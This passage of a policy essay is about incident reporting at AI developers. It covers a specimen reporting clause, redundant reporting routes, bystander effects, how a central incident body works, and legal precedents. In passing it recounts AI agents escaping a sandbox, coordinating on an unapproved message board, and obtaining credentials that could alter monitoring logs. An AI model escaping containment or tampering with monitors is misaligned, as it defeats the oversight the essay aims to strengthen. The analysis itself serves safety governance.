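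A developer could even use a duty to report against evaluators, by insisting that they report to the central body and then treating everything they reported as confidential. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The agreement should extend this protection to reports and state that reporting to the developer does not restrict what evaluators may tell their own organisation or a government. Developers will reasonably want exceptions for trade secrets and unfixed security flaws, but these can be narrow.

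### A specimen clause

The clause below makes direct reporting the normal route but keeps the forwarding duty, because some people will tell their supervisor regardless of the rule. The time limits are suggestions, based on the assumption that someone at the central body is always on duty.

1. This rule covers everyone who works for the company, including executives and lawyers. Contractors and outside testers have the same duties under their contracts.
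2. If you learn of an event on the reporting list, or have reasonable cause to suspect any other incident, tell the central body within one hour. It does not matter whether you saw the event yourself. You do not need to know its cause or whether the law requires a report.
3. Say what happened, when, and how you know. Leave all logs unaltered. Send further details when you have them.
4. Tell your supervisor at the same time, unless your report concerns your supervisor's conduct.
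5. If somebody tells you about such an event, in any form, send that person's own words to the central body within one hour, even if you think the report is mistaken. Add any comments separately. Do not delay the report, reword it or discourage the person from making it. If there is immediate danger, act on it straight away.
6. The central body will confirm receipt to the first reporter within one hour, and will later explain what it decided and why.
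7. Your duty under paragraph 2 or 5 ends when the central body confirms that it has the report. If you hear nothing within two hours of sending or passing on a report, telephone the central body's duty officer.
8. If you think that the central body's response is inadequate, you may go to the board's safety committee. You may go there first if you reasonably believe that reporting to the central body would be futile.
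9. Nothing in this rule limits your right to contact a public authority.

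## Adding second routes for the same report

Even with direct reporting and receipts, an incident stays hidden if the only engineer who saw it says nothing. Redundant reporting gives the same news another way to reach the central body. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the engineering idea of redundancy to a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave.

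A company can create a second route in five main ways, which protect against different failures.

| Form of redundancy | Nobody notices | Nobody reports | Someone holds the report | The centre does not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every witness reports | No | Yes | Yes, if they report directly or through different supervisors | No |
| Employee and supervisor both report | No | Only if the supervisor hears of the incident | Yes | No |
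| A separate channel bypasses management | No | Yes, where staff fear their manager | Yes | Only if it ends elsewhere, such as at a board committee |
| Automated logs go straight to the centre | Yes, for events the monitor covers | Yes, for the same events | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluators have their own route | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if they can go to the board or a government |

Automated logs are the only cheap protection against incidents that nobody notices, but they can't replace staff reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. The share could be quite different for incidents in which an agent escapes a sandbox, but a company that relied on monitors alone would probably miss many incidents.

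Several witnesses also help little if what they know stays in different places, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI. All the routes need to end at the same central body, or at least share a record.

### Outside evaluators

Most of these routes fail if the central body receives a report and ignores it. An outside evaluator can help because they work for a different employer and can compare the raw logs with the central body's records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It notes that staff may tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

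In practice, evaluators have had much less access than this. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report beyond an agreed description of the work. They arrived after the attack, so they could not have been a second route for reporting it.

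Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Sam Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Ongoing presence matters because evaluators who visit only after a serious incident depend on the developer to tell them that one has happened. If the internal chain loses the incident, they won't learn of it. America's nuclear regulator avoids this problem by stationing at least two resident inspectors at each power plant.

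Staff may censor themselves around resident evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see, and evaluators who stay for years may grow too friendly with the company. Periodic review of their findings by colleagues who work elsewhere would help with the second problem. The route to government will be hard to establish while developers host evaluators voluntarily, since a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. For now, evaluators will probably get at most a right to go to the board.

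### What a second route adds

The three-link chain in the earlier example delivered reports of 73% of the incidents that engineers noticed. If a company adds a second route with the same success rate, and the two routes fail independently, both will fail for 0.27², or about 7%, of incidents, so reports of the other 93% will get through. A third such route would raise this to 98%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each route's failures come from a cause that stops both routes at once. That cause blocks 0.2 × 0.27, or 5.4%, of incidents. Each route separately loses another 21.6%, and both lose the same incident in 0.216², or 4.7%, of cases. In total, both routes fail for about 10% of incidents, and at least one route delivers the other 90%.

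A third route with the same shared cause would bring the figure to about 94%, and adding more such routes could never raise it above 94.6%. Removing the shared cause from the original two routes would bring it to 95%, so it is better to look for shared causes in the existing routes before building another.

Downer gives several examples of backups that shared a weakness. The first Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers, so when a number too big for one computer made it shut down, the other had already failed for the same reason. On a Lockheed L-1011, all three engines failed because the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

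A reporting system can have similar weaknesses:

- **One manager.** The engineer's supervisor may also manage the staff who watch the automated alerts. If he decides that a stray connection is a configuration error, he can talk both of them out of reporting it.
- **One tool.** The monitor and the engineer may both depend on the same log. An agent with credentials for the monitoring tool, which OpenAI's agents obtained, could alter its records and blind everyone who relied on them.
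- **One legal hold.** A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that may matter in a lawsuit. It should not stop anyone from reporting, but lawyers may add a request not to discuss the matter, and cautious staff may apply that to every route. The hold should say explicitly that reports to the central body must continue.

The usual engineering remedy is to make the backups different. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so that one fault is less likely to make all three readings wrong. A developer could similarly have the network team watch outgoing connections while the research team reads the agents' logs. Even so, Downer reports that experiments with deliberately different designs found less benefit than full independence would give.

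Redundancy is also only one way to improve a chain. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) criticises the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought serious accidents inevitable in some complex systems, for considering no other engineering remedy. In the earlier example, letting the engineer write directly to the central body delivered 90% of reports, as many as two three-link chains with a shared cause of failure. Shortening the chain should therefore come first. Adding an independent three-link chain as a backup would then raise the share delivered to 97%.

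### When witnesses leave it to each other

The calculations above assume that a second witness behaves as she would alone. But people often do less when they expect somebody else to act. Diekmann (1985) modelled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Suppose n engineers separately see the same stray connection. Each gains b if at least one of them reports it, and anyone who reports it loses c in time or awkwardness, where c is smaller than b. Let q be the chance that a given engineer stays silent. An engineer who reports gets b − c for certain. If she stays silent, she gets b unless all the others are silent too, so her average gain is b(1 − q^(n−1)).

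If reporting were the better choice, everyone would report, and each would then do better by leaving it to the others. If silence were better, nobody would report, and each would then do better by speaking up. So in the only equilibrium where all the engineers behave alike, the two choices are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody reports is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

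In this model, adding witnesses makes the company less likely to hear of the incident. If the burden of reporting is a tenth of the benefit, a lone witness always reports. With two witnesses, each reports 90% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 1%. With ten, each reports only 23% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is about 8%. That chance approaches 10% as the group grows.

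In other equilibria, one particular person reports and the rest don't, though Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach these without coordination. An on-call rota coordinates the group by naming the person who must report. But if she misses the event, nobody else feels responsible, so a rota works better when everyone also has a duty to report.

Suppose each witness has a personal duty to report, and one who stays silent faces an expected penalty f whether or not a colleague reports. Here f is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the company discovers her silence. Silence is now worth at most b − f, while reporting is still worth b − c. If f is greater than c, reporting is always the better choice, however many others saw the event. A smaller penalty still helps, because it has the same effect as lowering the cost of reporting by f. If f is half of c, the chance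 that all ten witnesses stay silent falls from about 8% to under 4%.

The penalty has to apply even when somebody else has reported. If the company punishes witnesses only when nobody reports, each can still stay silent and hope that another will report. An expected penalty of twice what a witness loses by reporting, applied only in those cases, leaves a 6% chance that all ten say nothing. If the same penalty applied to every silent witness, none would have a reason to stay silent.

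### What bystanders do

The classic experiment supports only part of this model. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

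So individuals did leave it to each other to get help. But if five people each have an independent 31% chance of getting help, at least one will do so 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as the lone listener did.

The results are worse when people can see each other. Latané and Darley also let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but somebody reported it in only 38% of groups of three. If the three had acted independently, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan describes the likely mechanism as pluralistic ignorance, in which bystanders assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned.

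Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. But a strange line in a log is more ambiguous than a street fight, so witnesses at an AI developer should each send a short account before they discuss what they saw.

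### The argument over redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known case for redundancy in government in a 1969 essay, which objected to reformers who treated every overlap between public offices as waste. He cited a flight that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with other controls. He also cited the US Constitution, which divides power among branches, two legislative chambers and the states so that one part can make up for another's failure.

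Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a book on public transport in American cities. In Minneapolis–St Paul, two agencies with overlapping roles backed competing transport plans, so each had a reason to expose weaknesses in the other's plan. Bendor also argued that backups need not be fully independent to be useful. A second route helps as long as it sometimes works when the first fails, as in the calculation where two imperfectly separated routes still delivered 90%.

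Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that redundancy can backfire. He was writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. He raised three kinds of objection.

He calls the first danger common-mode error, in which an extra component can make the whole system fail in a new way. For example, an additional guard might secretly work for the terrorists. Downer illustrates the point with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Two engines give a 2.8% chance of disaster and four give 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing has used similar reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

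Social shirking is the same as the bystander problem. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard. Carroll (2004) recounts in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that the second pilot could not get a clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had correctly identified the helicopters.

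Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup exists. Downer points out that before the Challenger disaster, NASA was reassured by the second ring behind each of its unreliable O-rings. An AI developer with several monitors could likewise convince itself that a riskier test was safe.

The effect of shirking depends on how much less effective each person becomes as others are added. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) instead lowers effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. The table applies both models' assumptions to people who might report an incident and gives the chance that at least one does.

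| Witnesses | Each loses 15 points per added witness (Sagan) | Each loses 15% per added witness (Bunn) | Each loses 5% per added witness (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% |

A second witness helps under all three assumptions, but further witnesses help only under some. Bunn says no public data show which assumption is right for guards, and the same is probably true of engineers. He also suggests that people can be braver in larger groups. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if the force were larger. Similarly, an engineer may find it easier to report her team's mistake if she knows her colleagues have to report it too.

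Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's three problems. Common-mode error made security worse as the number of guards grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall as guards were added, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode error. The simulation is built from Sagan's own hypotheses, so it is better evidence that they are coherent than that they are true.

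Sagan's warning about common-mode error applies only weakly to reporting, because an extra report is much less dangerous than an extra aircraft engine. An extra report takes time to read and may spread details of an unfixed security flaw to more people. Shirking and overcompensation are more serious concerns. The best arrangement is probably two or three routes that are as independent of each other as possible, with every witness personally required to report.

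### When a colleague has already reported

Requiring a full report from every witness would be safe but annoying, and engineers would soon find a way around it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, warns that dedicated workers will defeat any safety measure that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

Pennsylvania's rule of one report per institution goes too far the other way. An AI developer could let an existing report discharge a second witness's duty on these conditions:

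1. She has seen the central body's receipt for it. A colleague's word is not enough.
2. The report covers the same event, including the same run and roughly the same time.
3. She adds her name as a witness, along with anything she knows that the report leaves out.

She should write down what she saw before she reads the earlier report, which may influence her memory or reassure her too soon. Two sentences would be enough, and the reporting system could then show her likely matches. Keeping this quick also makes it more likely that someone reports. If the burden of reporting fell from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth, all ten witnesses in the volunteer's dilemma would stay silent only 0.6% of the time, even without a penalty.

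An outage that hundreds of employees notice needs a further exception. The central body could announce that it knows about the outage and ask for reports only from people with new information. The announcement should give the start time and the systems affected, so that nobody mistakes a second incident for the first.

### Merging duplicates without losing detail

The central body should link duplicate reports under one incident number and keep every original unaltered, with its author and time of arrival. Deleting duplicates would save very little and could destroy evidence. A second engineer's report may contain the only mention of a password, or show that somebody knew about the incident two days earlier than the company thought, which could change a legal deadline. The combined record should use the earliest recognition time and the highest severity given in any report until someone checks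 them. It should also show where accounts conflict.

Similar reports aren't always duplicates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists as an unsolved question whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many. A company can avoid the question internally by giving each occurrence its own number and grouping them as a series. If a clerk instead merged reports of stray connections from five teams into one configuration error, the record would no longer show that the problem had recurred across teams. Staff should also be able to undo a merger, because two events that look identical at first may turn out to have different causes.

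Each reporter should still get a receipt and an explanation of the outcome. Placing an anonymous report beside a named colleague's account of the same meeting could reveal who wrote the anonymous one. The central body can link the two in its own files and restrict who may open the anonymous report. It should also record which route each report took and whether its author had already seen another report of the same incident, because it will need independent reports to estimate how many incidents it has missed.

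## Setting up the central body

Most second routes end at the same central body as the first, so they can't help if that body loses a report or does nothing with it. A developer should settle how the body works before an incident, because people trying to stop an agent have little time to argue about who signs what.

| Step | Choice to make in advance | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log and acknowledge the report | How little information counts as a report | Staff telephone to ask whether their reports arrived |
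| Merge duplicates | Who may link two reports, and who may separate them | One incident number covers events with different causes |
| Preserve evidence | Whether saving logs takes priority over repairs | Investigators ask for logs that a team has already overwritten |
| Sort by urgency | Which kinds of harm the scale measures | A case moves up only after a journalist or minister asks about it |
| Decide whether the incident is reportable | Who decides, and what happens if nobody does | Cases stay "under assessment" past the legal deadline |
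| Notify | Who may send the notice without approval | Finished notices wait for a signature |
| Tell the reporter the outcome | How much of the reasoning to share | Staff raise the same concern again elsewhere, or stop reporting |

### From the first message to a severity rating

If the engineer's message about the stray connection reaches the central body, the duty officer must decide whether it contains enough to count as a report. Drug safety has a usefully low standard for this. Under the European Medicines Agency's guidance, a report of a side effect is valid once it identifies a reporter, a patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected medicine. An AI developer could ask for a contact, the run or product, the event and the time. It should also log incomplete reports and ask for the missing details.

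OpenAI's published time limits for acknowledging reports are reasonable for a complaint about a manager's expenses but too slow for incidents. Its policy on raising concerns promises staff an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, according to the whistleblowing group AIWI. OpenAI aims to respond within three business days to outsiders who report security flaws. If an engineer reported an incident at six on a Friday evening, two business days would end on Tuesday evening, a day after New York's 72-hour deadline.

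Outsiders may wait longer. In September 2026 researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, used OpenAI's official programme to report a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. The report stalled until Patrick Wardle, one of the researchers, contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, according to a New York Times story of 29 September 2026. Intake has failed if people get results only through friends, regardless of what is in the log.

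The duty officer should next save the evidence before anyone repairs anything, unless someone is in danger, in which case stopping the agent comes first. On 5 July OpenAI's staff accidentally wiped the agents' message board when they restored a broken service. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends keeping technical context, which includes the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions, and organisational context, which includes the documented safeguards and the approvals. The organisational records are easier to forget. In the invented case they would include the plan for the run and the name of whoever approved the firewall settings. The central body should keep its copies where no agent's credentials work, and restrict access to any that contain users' conversations.

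Sorting reports by urgency is feasible even with a low reporting threshold. The 1,017 reports a year in the earlier example average fewer than three a day. Automated alerts would add many more, but the on-call staff for each monitor can check those against the reporting list first.

A poor severity scale is a bigger danger than a high volume of reports. Gomez and colleagues rated the Grok images and the psychological harm among ChatGPT users on a five-level scale that scored each kind of harm separately. Both cases scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none, although regulators had treated the harm as severe. Services Australia's "low" rating of the Medicare breach had a similar cause. A developer should score loss of control separately from damage and use the higher score to set the urgency. Staff should also review each rating when they learn new facts.

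A developer can test its scale on past incidents. For each incident in their study, Gomez and colleagues asked what evidence was available at different times and whether it would have triggered escalation. OpenAI could do the same with what its staff saw in May, June and July. If the 27 June alert were still classed as routine, OpenAI would need to change the scale.

### Deciding whether to notify, and who may do it

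A case can miss its deadline simply because nobody decides whether to report it. To prevent this, the central body sends the regulator a provisional notice by default if, after, say, 48 hours, nobody has ruled out a duty to report. That leaves a day to spare under New York's limit.

It should also be harder to close a case than to report it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60 cases a year need a decision, 20 of them are reportable, and each reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of the reportable cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. One reviewer would miss two reportable incidents a year and send two needless notices. If closing a case required two reviewers to agree, and they judged independently, the company would miss about one incident every five years and send about four needless notices a year. The two extra notices are a small burden, but the benefit shrinks if the reviewers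 share an office and a boss, because they will often make the same mistake.

The central body should be able to notify a regulator without executive approval. American nuclear plants have worked this way for decades. NUREG-0654, federal guidance from 1980, requires an emergency coordinator on every shift with authority to act "immediately and unilaterally", including to recommend protective measures to authorities outside the plant.

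Executives may fairly object that a notice could commit the company to an account that turns out to be wrong, frighten customers or start an investigation. A lawyer, if one is available, should therefore read the notice within a fixed time, perhaps an hour. Executives should hear of it no later than the regulator does, since the regulator may well telephone them. They can add information but shouldn't be able to hold the notice back. If their approval were required, they could filter out bad news just as a supervisor can lower in the chain, and they would have even more to lose from it.

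### Security, legal, safety or the board

A security team is the obvious place for the central body because it already has people on duty at night and access to the logs. But it may judge an event mainly by whether anyone broke in. OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki case but did not disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later explained that it had not done so because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

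Lawyers know the reporting rules best, but they must also limit the company's liability, so they may read a definition narrowly. Safety researchers are the best judges of strange model behaviour. However, they may belong to the same organisation that wants to release the model, and few will know what Illinois requires. A unit that answers to the board is the most independent of the four, but directors meet too rarely to handle a 24-hour deadline and may never have read an agent's log.

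The most workable arrangement is probably a small unit with staff from security, legal and safety. Its head would report to the board's safety committee, and only that committee could dismiss them. The security team's night shift could receive reports overnight, as long as it has to wake the unit's duty officer for anything urgent.

It matters which executives have a say over the central body. OpenAI employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved. A president usually also has release dates to meet. If the central body answered to the president, its head would be reporting incidents to someone with a reason to hope they were minor.

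### A named person or a committee

European medicines law puts one named person in charge of each company's safety monitoring. Directive 2001/83/EC requires every company that holds a licence to sell a medicine to have "permanently and continuously" at its disposal a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (monitoring medicines for side effects). This person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give regulators the person's name and contact details. A 2012 implementing regulation requires the person to have enough authority to influence how the company monitors safety. Under European Medicines Agency guidance, the person is the regulators' 24-hour contact, with a backup for absences.

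In practice a whole department processes the reports, and she can delegate tasks to it. The duty to report side effects stays with the company. The rules also don't say that she may file a report over the chief executive's objection, so an AI developer that copied the model would have to add that power.

A committee has more expertise than one person and is harder for an angry executive to intimidate. But it can be hard to tell who in a committee is responsible for a decision. In the GM ignition switch case, witnesses repeatedly told Anton Valukas that they had raised the problem and that a proposed solution had died in some committee. He found it almost impossible to identify who was supposed to have made the decision.

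Committees are also hard to assemble at night. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of answering the phone within an hour. A committee that needs all three members could meet on only 51% of nights, and one that needs any two of the three could meet on 90%. If a named officer and a deputy can each act alone, at least one of them would be available on 96% of nights.

A named officer can still act only on the reports that reach her. In 2012 the European Medicines Agency announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports from an American patient support programme that Roche, the Swiss drug company, had not assessed as possible side effects. They included 15,161 deaths, and nobody knew whether the medicines had caused any of them. The agency later concluded that the medicines' benefits still outweighed their risks. Roche had to have a qualified person throughout, but the programme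 had collected the reports for another purpose, much as a research team might keep a spreadsheet of odd agent behaviour for a paper.

An AI developer would do best to give the decision to a named officer and have a committee check her work afterwards. The committee could read a sample of closed cases each month, when there is no deadline and no need to reach members at night.

### What developers have published

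*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* reconstructs how a typical frontier developer governs itself, using published frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other public documents and current law. The public record describes monitoring and access controls in some detail, and the study finds a named decision-maker who can expand a model's use. It finds nobody named as responsible for incident reporting or as having authority to pause or restrict an AI system. Developers may well have assigned someone to report incidents or to pause or restrict systems without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

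OpenAI's governance framework has the same gap. It lists seven people or groups that may propose changes to its text, including the head of preparedness and the general counsel, but does not say who decides whether to notify a regulator. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for compliance in California and another, in Ireland, responsible for compliance in Europe. It also mentions separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, but does not say who chooses between them when an agent's misbehaviour is also a break-in. The framework includes round-the-clock incident response in its list of security controls, but gives no hours in its description of the AI safety plan.

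OpenAI has published more about how it will tell the public. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, covers cases in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Staff can ask OpenAI to publish a case, but technical staff decide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that an incident need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern to qualify, and that the framework covers unapproved coordination between AI systems, so the wiki case would now appear to qualify.

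The framework has three tracks:

| Track | Time until publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days, or 8 to 10 calendar days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days, or 16 to 18 calendar days |
| Larger investigation | Longer, with no fixed limit reported |

Fried and Sabin report that the slowest track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents most likely to have harmed someone outside the company therefore have no firm deadline, while simpler cases do. This is partly excusable, because publishing details before a victim has fixed the flaw could invite another attack. But OpenAI's own staff choose the track, so they also decide whether a deadline applies at all. Fried and Sabin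 do not say what event starts the count of days, which would also affect how useful the deadlines are.

Even so, the timetable improves on OpenAI's earlier practice. The company admitted that it had often waited until it could report several cases together or had added them to the documentation for a new model. The oldest of the six cases it published in September dated from the previous October.

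Employees whose request for publication fails can appeal to senior leadership, the group with the most to lose from bad publicity. AIWI says that under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, a safety concern may go as a last step to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent than senior leadership. It would be sensible to let publication disputes go there too.

These deadlines do not cover reports to regulators. A case on the larger investigation track may have to be reported to California authorities within 24 hours, so the central body must decide on legal notice separately from deciding on publication. OpenAI says it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

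### Early notice and tested contacts

The central body will often have to notify someone before it understands what happened. American nuclear plants handle this by reporting in two stages. The operator telephones the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and sends a written report on most such events within 60 days. The call only has to give the regulator enough information to decide whether to act.

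An AI developer's first notice could be just as short. It should state which system the agent reached, when, whether the access has ended and what the recipient should do immediately. It should separate confirmed facts from suspicions, say when the next update will come and give the phone number of someone who can answer questions. Later notices should begin with what has changed. OpenAI's framework allows an initial public notice before an investigation ends, although legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

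Early facts are sometimes wrong, and a developer that sends three corrections in a week will look careless. Regulators can help by not punishing honest mistakes in a first notice. Even a premature notice lets recipients watch their logs, which they may have deleted by the time a notice arrives a month later.

A notice also has to reach somebody who is on duty. Information Age's timeline shows that Services Australia had a 24-hour cybersecurity operations centre while OpenAI's email sat unread in the public inbox. The agency could have responded that night if the message had gone to the centre. US nuclear regulations require plants to test their communication links with the regulator and neighbouring governments every month. A frontier developer could easily do the same with the few authorities to which it owes reports and with the main national cyber agencies. It would find most dead addresses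 by sending one test message a month and recording how long each reply took.

No developer can test contacts at every organisation its agents might reach, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations. If a developer has no tested contact at a victim organisation, it should write to the victim and the national cyber agency at the same time, then telephone if neither replies within a few hours. It should count the notice as delivered only when a person confirms receipt.

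### A duty to answer

The Times account of OpenAI shows why the last step, telling the person who reported a problem what came of it, needs as much care as the first. Two employees warned executives about weak monitoring, and the executives answered that the tests had to stay on schedule. That answer did not address whether the monitoring was adequate, so a rule that merely required a reply would have changed nothing.

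Two employees also said that workers had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about vulnerabilities in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said OpenAI dismissed the questions or acted on them too slowly. Outsiders had similar experiences. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

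Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the Times that the company had internal channels for reporting safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws raised by independent researchers. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The employees spoke anonymously, although the Times saw some of the messages, and they are not neutral witnesses, because the company had rejected their advice. OpenAI does sometimes listen to its staff. The day before the story appeared, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised.

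A duty to answer should require a written reply within a fixed time, perhaps two working days for a warning and much less for a live incident. The reply should state what the central body found, what it will do, who decided and what new fact would change the decision. It should also address the safety question itself. The company could cite a release date as its reason for accepting a risk, but not as evidence that the risk was small. Whenever executives decline to act on a warning that the central body supports, the board's safety committee should receive both the warning and the reply. Under this rule, the two OpenAI employees might still have lost the argument, but the directors would have known months before the attack that executives had put the schedule first.

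## Enforcing the duties and protecting those who report

Staff will reliably follow a reporting rule only if ignoring it is riskier for them than obeying it. An employer can discipline an engineer who stays silent, but reporting something embarrassing may also hurt her career. She has a lot to lose, since median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, according to self-reported data cited in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026).

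If an employee thinks there is a 2% chance that reporting will cost her a year's pay, her expected loss is about $11,000. The threat of losing the same amount for staying silent outweighs this only if she thinks the company has more than a 2% chance of finding out. In the volunteer's dilemma, protecting people who report and punishing those who don't work in the same way, but protection may achieve more because silence is hard to detect.

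### Penalties at each level

Penalties can fall at any link in the chain, and what an employer or regulator has to prove varies from link to link.

| Who fails | Example | What someone must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee who stays silent | Danish air traffic controllers since 2001 | She knew of the event and did not report it | Possible prosecution |
| A supervisor who holds a report | The forwarding duty in the specimen clause | He received the news and did not pass it on in time | Discipline by the employer |
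| An officer who does not notify the regulator | US nuclear rule 10 CFR Part 21 | He failed to notify "knowingly and consciously" | Civil penalty |
| An executive who conceals an incident | Joseph Sullivan of Uber | He obstructed an inquiry or hid a crime | Criminal conviction |
| A company whose executives are not told | First American | Its procedures were inadequate | $487,616 settlement |

Part 21 implements a 1974 statute that places a reporting duty on individual executives. According to NRC's *Code of Federal Regulations*, it covers any director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies parts for a nuclear facility. The duty begins when that person obtains information that reasonably indicates a safety defect or a breach of the rules. NRC's *§ 21.61 Failure to notify* sets their penalty by reference to the Atomic Energy Act. Congress raised the maximum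 to $100,000 per violation per day in 1980, and inflation adjustments have since taken it above $300,000.

An officer can't "knowingly" fail to report something that nobody has told him. Part 21 addresses this by regulating how information reaches him. The firm must have procedures for evaluating possible defects, normally within 60 days of discovery, and for telling a responsible officer within five working days after the evaluation ends. He then has two days to notify the commission. These deadlines are far too long for an escaped agent, but an AI law could copy the structure with shorter ones. The penalty for plant licensees also doesn't require knowledge, so an officer's ignorance may protect him but not the company that operates the plant.

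The statute, which Virginia Tech reproduces, excuses a person from notifying the commission only if they have "actual knowledge" that it already has adequate information. A second witness who must see the central body's receipt before being excused from reporting faces much the same test.

### First American: executives who did not know

On 24 May 2019 a journalist told First American, a large American title insurer, that a flaw in its document-sharing software had exposed more than 800 million images, some of which showed Social Security numbers and financial details. The company issued a press statement that evening and filed a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) four days later. The SEC's order of June 2021 found that the executives responsible for these statements did not know that the company's security staff had identified the flaw months earlier and missed the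 company's deadline for fixing it. New York's financial regulator separately alleged that the company had misclassified the flaw as low severity.

SEC rules require public companies to maintain procedures that bring relevant information to the people who decide what to disclose, so the SEC could bring its case against First American without showing that anybody had lied. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

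The First American case is probably the closest precedent for penalising a broken internal chain. The same theory would fit OpenAI's handling of the outage on 5 July, when the leaders in charge did not know about the agents' message board. But the rule covers only companies that file reports with the SEC, and First American's penalty was less than an hour's revenue.

A later case also weakened the theory. The SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to enter US government networks. Among other things, the SEC alleged that staff had underrated the severity of two earlier incidents, so the company's response plan did not send them to top executives. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed that claim, reasoning that errors in applying a reasonable system do not prove that the system is deficient. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The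 judge's view is fair to companies, since every central body will misjudge some reports. But it means a regulator may need evidence of repeated failures, and most of that evidence will be in the company's records.

### Sullivan: an executive who knew

At Uber, news of a breach did reach a senior executive, Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer. In November 2016, ten days after he had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about an earlier breach, hackers told the company that they had found another way in. They had taken data on about 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The commission did not learn of the breach until new managers disclosed it a year later.

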